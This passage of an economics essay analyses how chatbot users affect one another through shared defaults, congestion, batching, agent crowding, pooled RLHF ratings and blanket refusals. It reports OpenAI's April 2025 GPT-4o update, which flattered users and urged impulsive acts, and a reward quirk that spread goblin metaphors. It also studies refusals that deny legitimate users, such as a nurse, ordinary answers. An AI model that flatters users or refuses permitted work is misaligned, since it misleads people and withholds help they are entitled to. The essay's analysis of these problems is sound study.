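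Chang also narrows what counts as external. If a person wants, for moral reasons, not to come across pornography, he regards that as a legitimate reason to restrict its public display, because her wish concerns her own experience. If Dan posted his chatbot's jokes where Ruth was likely to see them, her objection to seeing them would count in the same way, but her objection to his reading them alone would not.

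### Reasons to count them

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count every preference, including objectionable ones. They argue that any measure of welfare that depends on something besides each person's utility must sometimes favour a policy that leaves everyone worse off. For example, a provider that considered only what Ruth and Dan each want for their own account would let Dan have the setting, even though both would prefer the alternative.

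Chang would ignore external preferences when people disagree and respect them when everyone wants the same thing. He admits that this breaks some technical conditions that theorists often impose on measures of welfare, but he thinks those conditions are too strict. His rule would let Ruth and Dan make their bargain without letting 10 million people overrule Dan.

A simpler argument for counting Ruth's objection is that it can be measured the way Dan's enjoyment usually is, by what each would give up for it. If Ruth would really pay 50 cents, she would go without something else worth 50 cents to her. Economists seldom ask why people want things. Chang quotes W. Michael Hanemann's remark that no economist estimating the demand for fish ever left out the Catholics who ate it from a sense of duty. The remark supports counting preferences with moral sources, but those Catholics were choosing their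 own food, and Ruth objects to what other people's assistants say.

Economists sometimes count people's preferences about things far from their own lives. For example, many people would pay to preserve a remote wilderness they will never visit, and economists call that amount its *existence value*. They estimate it by *contingent valuation*, which means asking people in surveys how much they would pay. If the wilderness counts for someone who will never see it, Dan's jokes might also count for Ruth.

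Question 4 of the test, whether she would bear the cost if she never learned of the other person's use, does not separate the two cases, because a person who never hears that a forest has gone feels no distress about it either. A better distinction is that Dan's conversations are part of his private life, while an empty wilderness is not part of anyone's. This distinction is imperfect too, because people can also value a rare bird on a farmer's land, and protecting the bird limits what the farmer may do. Some economists avoid the problem by objecting to counting such concerns at all. Chang cites Paul Milgrom among those who would leave ethical and altruistic values out of cost-benefit analysis altogether, and Yew-Kwang Ng, who argues that counting people's concern for one another counts the same welfare several times.

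The comparison with wilderness therefore shows that economists have no general rule against counting such preferences, but not that they should value a stranger's private conversation the same way they value a forest.

### Offence and prediction

Saari and Petron give an example that separates dislike from danger. The colour of a man's shirt is his own business even if others think it ugly. But in some cities, wearing the wrong colour signals support for a rival gang and can lead to a killing, so people who object to it there are objecting to what may happen next.

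Suppose Ruth also complains that other people's chatbots give misleading answers about taxes. If she only hates the thought of it, this is like her complaint about the jokes. If she expects a worse-informed electorate to vote for policies that will cost her money, she is making a prediction, and it would matter to her even if she had never heard of the chatbots. Several things have to be true:

- The answers really are inaccurate.
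- People believe them, and would otherwise have believed something better.
- Enough of them vote differently to change a policy.
- The change makes her worse off.

Researchers can check the first claim by comparing answers with the tax code, and test the second with experiments on whether chatbots change beliefs. The last two are harder to measure, but they are still factual. If all four hold, her loss counts on every view described here. Mill would call it harm to others, and Dworkin would call her wish to avoid it personal, because it is about her own money.

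People who are offended have a motive to predict harm, so the prediction needs independent evidence. It also needs a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on how people vote. If the answers are accurate and voters come to share values that Ruth dislikes, the electorate is not worse informed, and her objection to their values is again an external preference.

### What a provider could do with the complaint

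Suppose Ruth asks the provider to withdraw the irreverent setting for everyone. Changing her own settings would not help, because she is already content with them. If she predicts some harm beyond the offense, the provider can look for evidence of it. If she is only offended, Mill and Dworkin would have the provider leave Dan's setting alone, however many such complaints it receives. The provider could still help her avoid the jokes, for example by keeping them out of public collections of users' chats.

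A provider that agreed with Kaplow and Shavell would have to find out how much the setting is worth to everyone, including people who don't use it. Letters are poor evidence of this, because people who mind the setting have more reason to write than people who are glad that strangers can joke freely. The provider would need something like the surveys used to value wilderness, and it would have to withdraw the setting if the objections outweighed the benefits.

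For Gibbard and Chang, Dan keeps the setting unless he agrees to give it up. Sen's approach would add a question about priorities, namely whether Ruth would want strangers to have a say over her own chatbot. Dan may dislike the prayers it writes for her as much as she dislikes the jokes his chatbot writes for him.

The provider could also settle the matter before any letters arrive. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers constitutional rights that all members of a community agree on in advance. Conflicts like Sen's can still occur, but they should be rare and do little harm if the constitution's writers protected the right actions. OpenAI's division between rules that nobody can override and defaults that users can change serves a similar purpose, although OpenAI decides where the boundary lies without a vote by its users.

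## Crowding on shared computers and from shared advice

Ruth wouldn't know about Dan's jokes unless someone told her, but she might notice his use of the provider's computers. If Dan and thousands of others send long jobs just before she asks a question, she waits longer for her answer. This delay is the clearest case of some users actually making another worse off.

### The best size for a club

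Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, declined to sort goods into private and public ones in advance. He argued that what you get from any good depends on how many people you share it with, even if the good is a pair of shoes. He therefore paired each good in a person's utility function with a second quantity:

Uⁱ = Uⁱ[(X₁, N₁), (X₂, N₂), …]

X₁ is the amount of the first good, and N₁ is the number of club members who share it. An extra member lowers everyone's share of the cost but, past some point, also crowds the others. The club has the right number of members when these two effects cancel.

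Buchanan's main example is a swimming pool. Suppose the pool costs 10,000 dollars a year, which *N* members split equally, and each member loses 1 dollar's worth of comfort a year for every person in the club. The yearly cost to each member is then

10,000/N + N

This comes to 250 dollars with either 50 or 200 members. The lowest cost is 200 dollars, at 100 members. The club can also enlarge the pool. Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains that a club has to choose the size of its pool and its membership together, because a larger pool has room for more people and more people can pay for a larger pool. A chatbot provider makes the same two choices when it buys machines and signs up subscribers.

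Buchanan's basic model treats members as identical, but chatbot users differ in how much they use the service. One subscriber asks for a recipe once a week while another runs programming jobs all day. A cap on the number of subscribers doesn't restrain the heavy user; doing so requires a charge for each use.

### Deriving the toll

Suppose someone sends a request while 1,000 people are waiting for answers, and it makes each of them wait 0.01 seconds longer. None of them can feel the delay, but together they lose 10 seconds. The sender bears none of this loss and barely notices it.

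Let *n* be the number of requests in progress, t(n) the seconds each one takes, *w* the value of a second of waiting, and B(n) the total value of the answers. The net benefit is

W(n) = B(n) − w·n·t(n)

and it is greatest where one more request adds nothing to it:

B′(n) = w·t(n) + w·n·t′(n)

The left side is what the last request is worth to its sender. The first term on the right is the sender's own wait, which the sender already takes into account. The second is the extra waiting for everyone else, which the sender ignores. A toll equal to the second term corrects this:

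T = w·n·t′(n)

If people value their time at 18 dollars an hour, or half a cent a second, the toll in the example is 5 cents. Someone whose answer is worth 4 cents more than their own wait would send the request if it were free, and the users as a group would lose 1 cent. With the toll, that person doesn't send it.

The provider has to calculate the toll based on the traffic that remains once people are paying it. If the toll deters enough requests to shorten the queue, 5 cents may be too much. Even with the right toll, there will be some waiting, because some answers are worth more than the delay they cause.

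A provider has its own reason to charge such a toll, since customers pay more for a faster service. But on a flat monthly subscription, an extra message costs the user nothing. Buchanan, in *How should Common-Access Facilities be Financed?*, attributes season tickets and club dues to the cost of charging for each use, which can be prohibitive. That explanation is weak for chatbots, because providers already measure use to enforce limits. A usage limit is a crude toll that is zero until the user reaches the limit and very high afterwards.

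### Limits that follow the load

In March 2026 Anthropic varied its usage limits by time of day, much like a congestion toll. According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), from 13 to 28 March it doubled users' five-hour allowances except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. On 26 March it announced that users on the free, Pro and Max plans would go through their allowances faster during those hours. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to growing demand and said weekly limits would stay the same, so people could avoid the loss by working at other times. Anthropic expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, but only around 2 per cent of those on the Max 20x plan, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

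On 6 May, Anthropic removed the peak-hour rule for Pro and Max accounts on Claude Code, its programming tool, and doubled the tool's five-hour limits, according to its announcement *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic had just arranged to use a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The timing is good evidence that the limits came from a shortage of machines.

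Other providers have also limited use. In November 2025 OpenAI restricted free users of Sora, its video generator, to six videos a day. The head of Sora wrote that "our gpus are melting", as IBTimes UK's *AI Chaos* (2025) reports, and offered extra videos for sale, which is a price per use. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, began limiting free use on 16 November 2026. InfoCity's *DeepSeek начал ограничивать бесплатный доступ из-за высокой нагрузки на серверы* (2026) describes daily message limits and a cap of 40,000 characters per request. DeepSeek did not announce the limits publicly, but it cited heavy server load in notices in its app.

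Some limits are tightened for reasons other than crowding. In late 2026 OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, and changed its accounting so that people using GPT-6.2 could reach their limit up to 40 per cent faster. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake", according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. By his account, the change was a price rise, and the dispute is between OpenAI and its customers.

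All these disputes are about how much of the service people get. None of them is about how the model should behave.

### Defaults that use up capacity

Some defaults do affect the queue. Higher *reasoning effort*, meaning more intermediate work before the model answers, takes more machine time. So do longer answers, because a model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Suppose high effort is worth 3 cents per request to each user, but delays the others by the 10 seconds in the earlier example, which they would pay 5 cents to avoid. A single user who switches to high effort gains 3 cents. If everyone switches, each also loses 5 cents to the delays that the others cause, and ends up 2 cents worse off. They would all be better off with a lower default, even though each would choose high effort individually.

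Crowding on shared computers played no part in Maya, Tom and Lena's dispute over frank criticism. A blunt answer takes no more machine time than a gentle one of the same length, so crowding gives the provider no reason to prefer either.

Defaults matter here because few people change them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users could choose their effort level, while people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not.

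Anthropic said it lowered the default effort because some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen, and because high effort used up a lot of their tokens. It did not say that it was trying to relieve its machines. Each user's wait fell on that user, so it was not an externality. Crowding probably mattered indirectly, because the token allowances that high effort used up were a way of rationing machines.

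The same is true of a change to answer length. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude Code to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later, after one test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. Shorter answers save capacity, but the stated aim was to make the model less wordy.

Automatic routing to cheaper models is more clearly linked to capacity. By May 2026, free ChatGPT users could send 10 requests to GPT-5.5 every five hours before the service moved them to a smaller "mini" version, according to 24 Канал's *Эпоха бесплатного ИИ подходит к концу* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* lists such downgrades among the controls that providers tightened as their infrastructure costs rose. The smaller model may behave differently, so a measure meant to save capacity can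 also change a user's defaults.

If the provider had twice as many machines at no extra cost, complaints about limits and downgrades would mostly disappear, since they are only about capacity. Some complaints about effort would remain, because some people would still prefer a quick answer to a thorough one, and their dispute is with the default.

### The same question in a different batch

Other people's requests can also change the wording of an answer. To make full use of its chips, a provider processes many requests together in a *batch*. No text passes from one request to another, but the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a different result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because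 the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model gives a score to every possible next token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always choose the top-scoring token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an answer changed at its 58th token when the model processed eight copies of the same prompt together. Batches of 32 and 128 copies did not change the answer.

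Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens. In a small Qwen model, batching changed the top token in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where the leading tokens were nearly tied. They cite rates of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent in earlier work on other models. Such rates add up over a long answer. A small model answered 256 maths problems in batches of 1 and again in batches of 32, and 53.8 per cent of its answers differed somewhere. The effect vanished at some text lengths, so none of these figures carries over to a commercial chatbot.

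*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Yuan, Li, Ding and colleagues, found that accuracy and answer length also varied across 12 set-ups. These differed in chips as well as batch size, so other users' requests cannot explain all of the variation.

This hardly harms most users. None of these experiments found that larger batches make answers worse on average, and chatbots usually add some randomness on purpose. It is a problem for a researcher or auditor who needs the same answer twice. But rounding cannot carry strangers' political or cultural settings into anyone else's answers.

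Both available remedies have drawbacks. Thinking Machines made all 1,000 answers identical by fixing the order of the sums, but a test job on a smaller model then took 42 seconds instead of 26. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their model to choose more decisively, which cut the share of differing answers to 38.1 per cent but lowered its maths test score from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. If a shared model were trained this way, everyone would use a less accurate model so that a few people could get more repeatable answers, and the remedy would itself become a contested default.

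### Fifty drivers with the same habit

More computers would not relieve crowding elsewhere. AI *agents*, which carry out tasks for users, may compete for roads, appointments or cheap electricity. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested what happens when such agents run on the same model and receive the same advice.

Fifty agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, repeatedly chose between two identical roads. If *n* of *N* drivers took a road, the trip lasted 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Each agent saw its own last five trips and a daily message. There were ten runs of 60 rounds for each kind of message:

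| Daily message | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one of the two roads. All ten groups were still stuck when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

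The jam put 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other. By the toll formula, each driver on the crowded road added 1.6 minutes to the trips of the 46 others, or about 74 minutes in total. A driver who switched would have spared them that delay and added only about 5 minutes in total for the 3 drivers on the other road. Switching would also have cut the driver's own trip from 95 minutes to 26. A toll corrects people who pursue their own interest and overlook everyone else's. These agents were acting against their own interest too, so the lack of a toll was not the main problem. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to the shared model, which led nearly every agent to respond to the warning of a crowd on one road by taking the other.

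Twelve groups of 20 people did much better, averaging about 62 minutes whether they received the warning or plain travel times. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. Of the 120 people who received the warning, 11 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size.

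The researchers then put people and agents on the same roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If users bear the delays from their agents' choices, the people who delegated the decision would lose and those who made it themselves would gain.

The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before choosing, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning does not reliably prevent the jam, because the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting jammed one road even with the tip alone. The instructions also told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing. The experiment did not test groups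 that combined different models, so it does not show directly that a variety of models would prevent the jam.

The agents' reaction to the warning is a default, since no user asked for it, and it slows other users down. But it is not contested, because nobody wants the jam. Unlike the remedy for the political answers, the remedy here is not a compromise between tastes. If every agent chose its road by coin toss, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes. Telling every agent to leave whichever road was slow yesterday would not work, because when nearly all the agents did that on their own, in the runs without a daily message, the jam moved from one road to the other each morning.

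## Training one model on everyone's feedback

Training can let one user's tastes affect another user's answers, which rounding in a shared batch does not do. A user who clicks the thumbs-up under a ChatGPT answer gives OpenAI evidence about what people like. If OpenAI trains a later version of the model on such clicks, everyone who uses that version gets the result, including people who have never rated anything.

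### From one person's rating to another person's answer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

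When the scores come from people's ratings, developers call the method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the usual version, a rater compares two answers and picks one. The standard assumption is that rater *n* picks answer A over answer B with probability

σ(uₙ(A) − uₙ(B)), where σ(a) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ)

Here uₙ is how much the rater values an answer. If she values both answers equally, she picks each half the time. If she values A 2 units more than the other, she picks it 88 per cent of the time. Ordinary RLHF fits a single model to all the raters' choices, ignoring who made which choice.

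Ratings affect nobody until the provider retrains the model. Whether they harm another user therefore depends on question 2 of the test, which allows for the default to change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system message that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

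The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

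Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that some users' ratings can worsen other users' answers, but it does not show by how much. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the same update without the clicks. Part of the harm also fell on the people who clicked. Someone who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may lose money on it, but that loss is not an externality. The externality is the harm to people who wanted an honest opinion and got flattery because others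 had rewarded it. The raters share responsibility for that harm with OpenAI, which chose how much their clicks would count.

OpenAI's later changes reduced the raters' influence. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. For GPT-5, released that month, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model's sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in conversations with free users and 75 per cent less common in those with paying users.

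In October 2025 OpenAI changed the default again, with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. Experts had more say over this default than raters did. But OpenAI still pooled some feedback. It trained GPT-5's router, which decided which model should answer each question, partly on which responses users preferred and when they switched models.

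Training aimed at one group can also change everyone's default even without user ratings. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to Nerdy answers with metaphors about goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, yet during training the creatures became more common in other answers at nearly the same rate as in Nerdy ones. OpenAI says the habit spread because it reused some of the model's own answers as training examples. It retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and picked up the habit too.

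OpenAI set the reward, so the people who chose the Nerdy personality did not cause this. But the episode shows that two settings that share one set of weights can affect each other during training, even if each user sees only one of them.

### One vector for everybody

OpenAI's accounts explain how feedback reaches other users but don't quantify what each user gains or loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to calculate these gains and losses.

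They describe each answer by a list of features, such as how blunt and how brief it is. For a question *z* with two possible answers, αz is the difference between the answers' features. A second list, θₙ, records how much person *n* values each feature. If the model gives the first answer with probability pz, its *impact vector* is

ψ = average over all questions of (pz − ½) αz

This measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss between the two answers would. Person *n*'s welfare is then

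Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

The dot stands for an *inner product*, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Suppose a model's impact is 0.3 for bluntness and −0.1 for brevity. A person who values these features at 2 and 1 gets 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who values them at −1 and 2 gets −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, and would be better off with the coin toss.

ψ is the same for everyone, like the quantity *x* in Samuelson's condition. Total welfare is therefore the inner product of ψ with the average of everyone's θ, or with a weighted average if some people count for more.

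The impact vector makes the problem easier because welfare is a simple linear function of it, but a complicated function of the model's parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat faces, and that every impact inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the parameters. In principle, a provider could decide how the model should affect people's welfare and then work out which model would do that. Total welfare is highest when the model always gives the answer that the average preference favours.

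### Pooled ratings as a lottery

Ordinary RLHF does something else. If the questions in training come up as often as they do in use, the trained model's impact is

ψ = average over all questions of (μz − ½) αz

where μz is the share of ratings that favour the first answer. This is the same formula as before, with the raters' choices in place of the model's. For everyone's welfare, the model is therefore equivalent to a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and answers as that rater would.

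Suppose Maya, Tom and Lena rate frank and reserved answers equally often, and each always picks the kind they prefer. Only Maya prefers frank answers, so the trained model is frank a third of the time. Compared with the reserved default, this is worth 2 dollars a month to Maya, −1 to Tom and about −0.67 to Lena, for a total of 0.33. An always frank default would be worth 1 dollar in total, and a model that was frank half the time would be worth 0.50. The trained model does worse than either because the ratings show which answer Maya prefers but not that she cares twice as much as Tom.

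Real raters are less consistent, and this helps a little because people with strong preferences choose more predictably than people with weak ones. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a lottery over people's ideal models can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total. The worst case arises when a few people strongly want something that most people mildly oppose.

The lottery also gives more tickets to people who rate more often. If Tom rated ten times as often as each of the others, only one answer in twelve would be frank. Raters may also gain by misreporting what they like or how much, depending on how the provider combines the ratings.

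### What one person's inclusion costs the others

To measure a *participation externality*, Wojtowicz and colleagues compare a model trained on everyone with one trained on everyone except person *n*. The effect of *n*'s inclusion on another person *m* is

Γ(n, m) = θₘ · (ψ − ψ₋ₙ)

where ψ₋ₙ is the impact of the model trained without *n*. The effect is positive if *n* moves the model in a direction that *m* likes. Adding up the effects on everyone else gives the amount on which economists base the Clarke tax, a charge on people whose preferences change a group decision.

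With three users, the result depends on how the provider combines their preferences:

| Person included | Effect on the other two if the provider maximizes total value | Effect on the other two if it pools ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | −5.00 | −1.67 |
| Tom | 0 | −0.67 |
| Lena | 0 | −0.50 |

In the middle column, Maya's ratings switch the default to frank, as before. Counting Tom's or Lena's ratings changes nothing, because the default would still be frank if either person were left out. In the last column, each person's ratings change the model a little. Without Tom, half the answers would be frank instead of a third, so including him costs Maya $1 and saves Lena $0.33.

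Removing a person altogether is a drastic comparison when the question is about one more click. For that, Wojtowicz and colleagues define the *marginal alignment externality*, the change in welfare from giving slightly more weight to one person's ratings on one question. For total welfare it is the product of two factors:

(the rater's chance of picking the first answer − the model's) × (how strongly total welfare responds to that question)

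A rater who agrees exactly with the model therefore has no marginal effect, and neither does anyone who rates a question that doesn't affect welfare.

Giving one person's ratings more weight can change total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF makes these effects average to zero, whereas the best possible weighting makes each of them zero. Suppose more weight on one person's ratings would add 0.1 to total welfare, and more weight on another's would subtract 0.1. The effects average to zero, as they do under ordinary RLHF, but moving some weight from the second person to the first would still raise the total. A provider that discards the raters' identities cannot shift weight between them in this way.

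### Floors for the harmed, limits on the costly

A provider may want to limit how much anyone loses, as well as maximize the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a *welfare floor*, which requires each person's welfare to stay above some level:

θₙ · ψ ≥ bₙ

Each person's floor could be zero, so that nobody does worse than with a coin toss, or it could allow them to lose up to 5 per cent of the most they could gain. The best model under such floors maximizes total welfare after giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor.

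If the provider promises Tom that he will lose at most $1.50 a month, it can make no more than half of the answers frank, which lowers the total from $1 to $0.50. Counting each of Tom's dollars as $1.33 gives the same result. With that weight, Maya's gain of $6 equals Tom's weighted loss of $4 plus the other loss of $2, so the provider has no reason to prefer a franker model.

Their second constraint, an *externality bound*, limits how far the average welfare of everyone except person *n* may fall below a reference level. If one person's preferences would push the others' average below that limit, that person gets less weight relative to the others. Suppose the reference level is welfare under the reserved default, and Tom and Lena together may lose at most 2.50 dollars. Then half of the answers can again be frank, and each of Tom's and Lena's dollars counts as 1.20, while each of Maya's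 still counts as 1.

The two rules lead to the same model, but one protects Tom and the other restrains Maya. The floor, which protects Tom from a loss, also makes him appear to impose one on the others. If he left, his floor would no longer apply and every answer would be frank. Maya would gain 3 dollars and Lena would lose 1, so including Tom costs the others 2 dollars overall, whereas it cost them nothing without the floor.

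### The Community Alignment results

Wojtowicz and colleagues found the same pattern in real preferences. They used Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of chatbot answers by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it at Meta and presented it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

Zhang and colleagues built the dataset because raters can choose only among the answers they see. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41 per cent of the preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, on average. Asking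 for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent, so Community Alignment uses that method.

This limits what we can blame other users for. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a loss and wants religious comfort. If the model offers raters only secular answers, no one can vote for a religious one, so pooled training will not produce it. The person's complaint is then mainly about the provider's choice of candidate answers, not other people's ratings.

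Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses. They reduced the answers to 15 features, estimated each person's preferences, and calculated the welfare effects of several ways of combining them. Their findings come from these calculations, not from a chatbot in use:

- Welfare varied widely under the model that maximized the total, under ordinary RLHF and under an equal lottery over people's ideal models. In all three cases some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss.
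- The equal lottery lost 26 per cent of the best possible total. In three other datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, the loss ranged from 15.7 to 41.8 per cent and was smaller where people agreed more.
- Floors removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, and tighter floors lowered it further. A small number of protected people accounted for the cost, and including them was expensive for everyone else.

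All of this assumes that preferences are *linear*, meaning that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of features. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be complicated. In the earlier example of political balance, each user's loss grew with the square of the distance from their ideal. That preference is linear if the features include both *x* and *x*². A missing feature is a bigger problem. For example, someone who wants blunt comments on code but gentle ones on poems will look indifferent to bluntness if it is the only feature recorded.

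To test the assumption, Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms. On Community Alignment, the model with these terms predicted 77.3 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 74.5 per cent without them, but its probabilities were less accurate. If people's preferences did include the squared terms, ignoring them would reduce total welfare by 4 per cent. The estimates of how much one person harms another are much less reliable. Separate estimates from two random halves of each person's choices had a correlation of only 0.39. The general finding that protection involves a loss of welfare therefore deserves more confidence than any claim that a particular annotator harms another.

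### Is being counted an externality?

There is a straightforward case for calling this an externality. Maya's ratings change the answers that Tom and Lena receive. They did not agree to this, and nobody charges her for it. The effect is also real, not pecuniary.

The objection is that any fair count of votes has the same effect. When people disagree, the only way to ensure that nobody's preferences harm anyone else is to ignore everyone's. The harm is also mutual, since leaving Maya out would cost her 6 dollars. Both losses are external costs in Buchanan and Tullock's sense, and that definition gives no reason to single her out.

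The objection is stronger if the frank default is worth 4 dollars to Maya instead of 6. The total is then −1, so a provider that maximizes total value chooses the reserved default. Maya's participation externality falls to zero, while including Tom costs Maya and Lena a total of 2 dollars and including Lena costs Maya and Tom a total of 1 dollar, even though Tom and Lena want the same things as before. The measure assigns the cost to anyone whose inclusion changes the decision, whether or not that person is at fault.

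The objection seems right about the mere fact of being counted. A participation externality is a useful measure of someone's influence, but not a reason to reduce it. Tom's protection is meant to limit what Maya's preferences do to him, so it would be perverse to tell him that it is a harm he does to her.

Counting people badly, by contrast, creates a Pareto-relevant externality. Under pooled ratings, only a third of the answers are frank. Making them all frank would give Maya another $4 and cost Tom and Lena a total of $3.33, so Maya could compensate them and still gain. This externality runs in the opposite direction from Tom's original complaint, because his and Lena's ratings keep most of the answers reserved. The provider could fix it by giving more weight to strong preferences, without excluding or charging anyone. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode was similar in one respect,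 because it let people keep rating answers but changed how it used the ratings.

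## Restricting everyone because of what a few users do

Users can also change a default without rating anything. Some use a model's answers to do harm, and others are harmed themselves. If the provider cannot tell these users from the rest, it may refuse a request from anyone or give everyone a more guarded answer.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot which common medicines are dangerous together, and it refuses because poisoners ask the same question. If the poisoners stopped using the chatbot but the default stayed the same, it would still refuse her. She would be better off only once the provider relaxed the default, so by the four-question test her loss comes through the default. A poisoner's victim, by contrast, is harmed outside the model.

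### A thousand people with one question

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. Two of them would each use the answer to cause $50,000 of harm to outsiders, and the other 998 would each gain $80 from it. The provider can answer everyone, refuse everyone, or spend $5 per person on a check that stops only those two.

| Policy | Gain to legitimate users | Harm to outsiders | Cost of checking | Total |
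|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 79,840 | 100,000 | 0 | −20,160 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everyone | 79,840 | 0 | 5,000 | 74,840 |

Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone, but checking is much better than either. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If it caught only one of the two misusers, the total would still be $24,840.

Without a check, the decision to answer everyone depends on a very small number of misusers. With one misuser instead of two, answering everyone would be worth 29,920 dollars. Answering everyone stops being worthwhile when about 0.16 per cent of the people asking are misusers, and a provider will seldom know the share that precisely.

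How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on what the misusers could do without the answer. If one of them could get it from another chatbot, refusing would prevent only $50,000 of harm and cost the legitimate users $79,840, so the provider should answer.

No policy in the table produces both the harm to outsiders and the loss to legitimate users, so adding them together would wrongly blame the two misusers for 179,840 dollars.

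### ChatGPT's mental health restrictions

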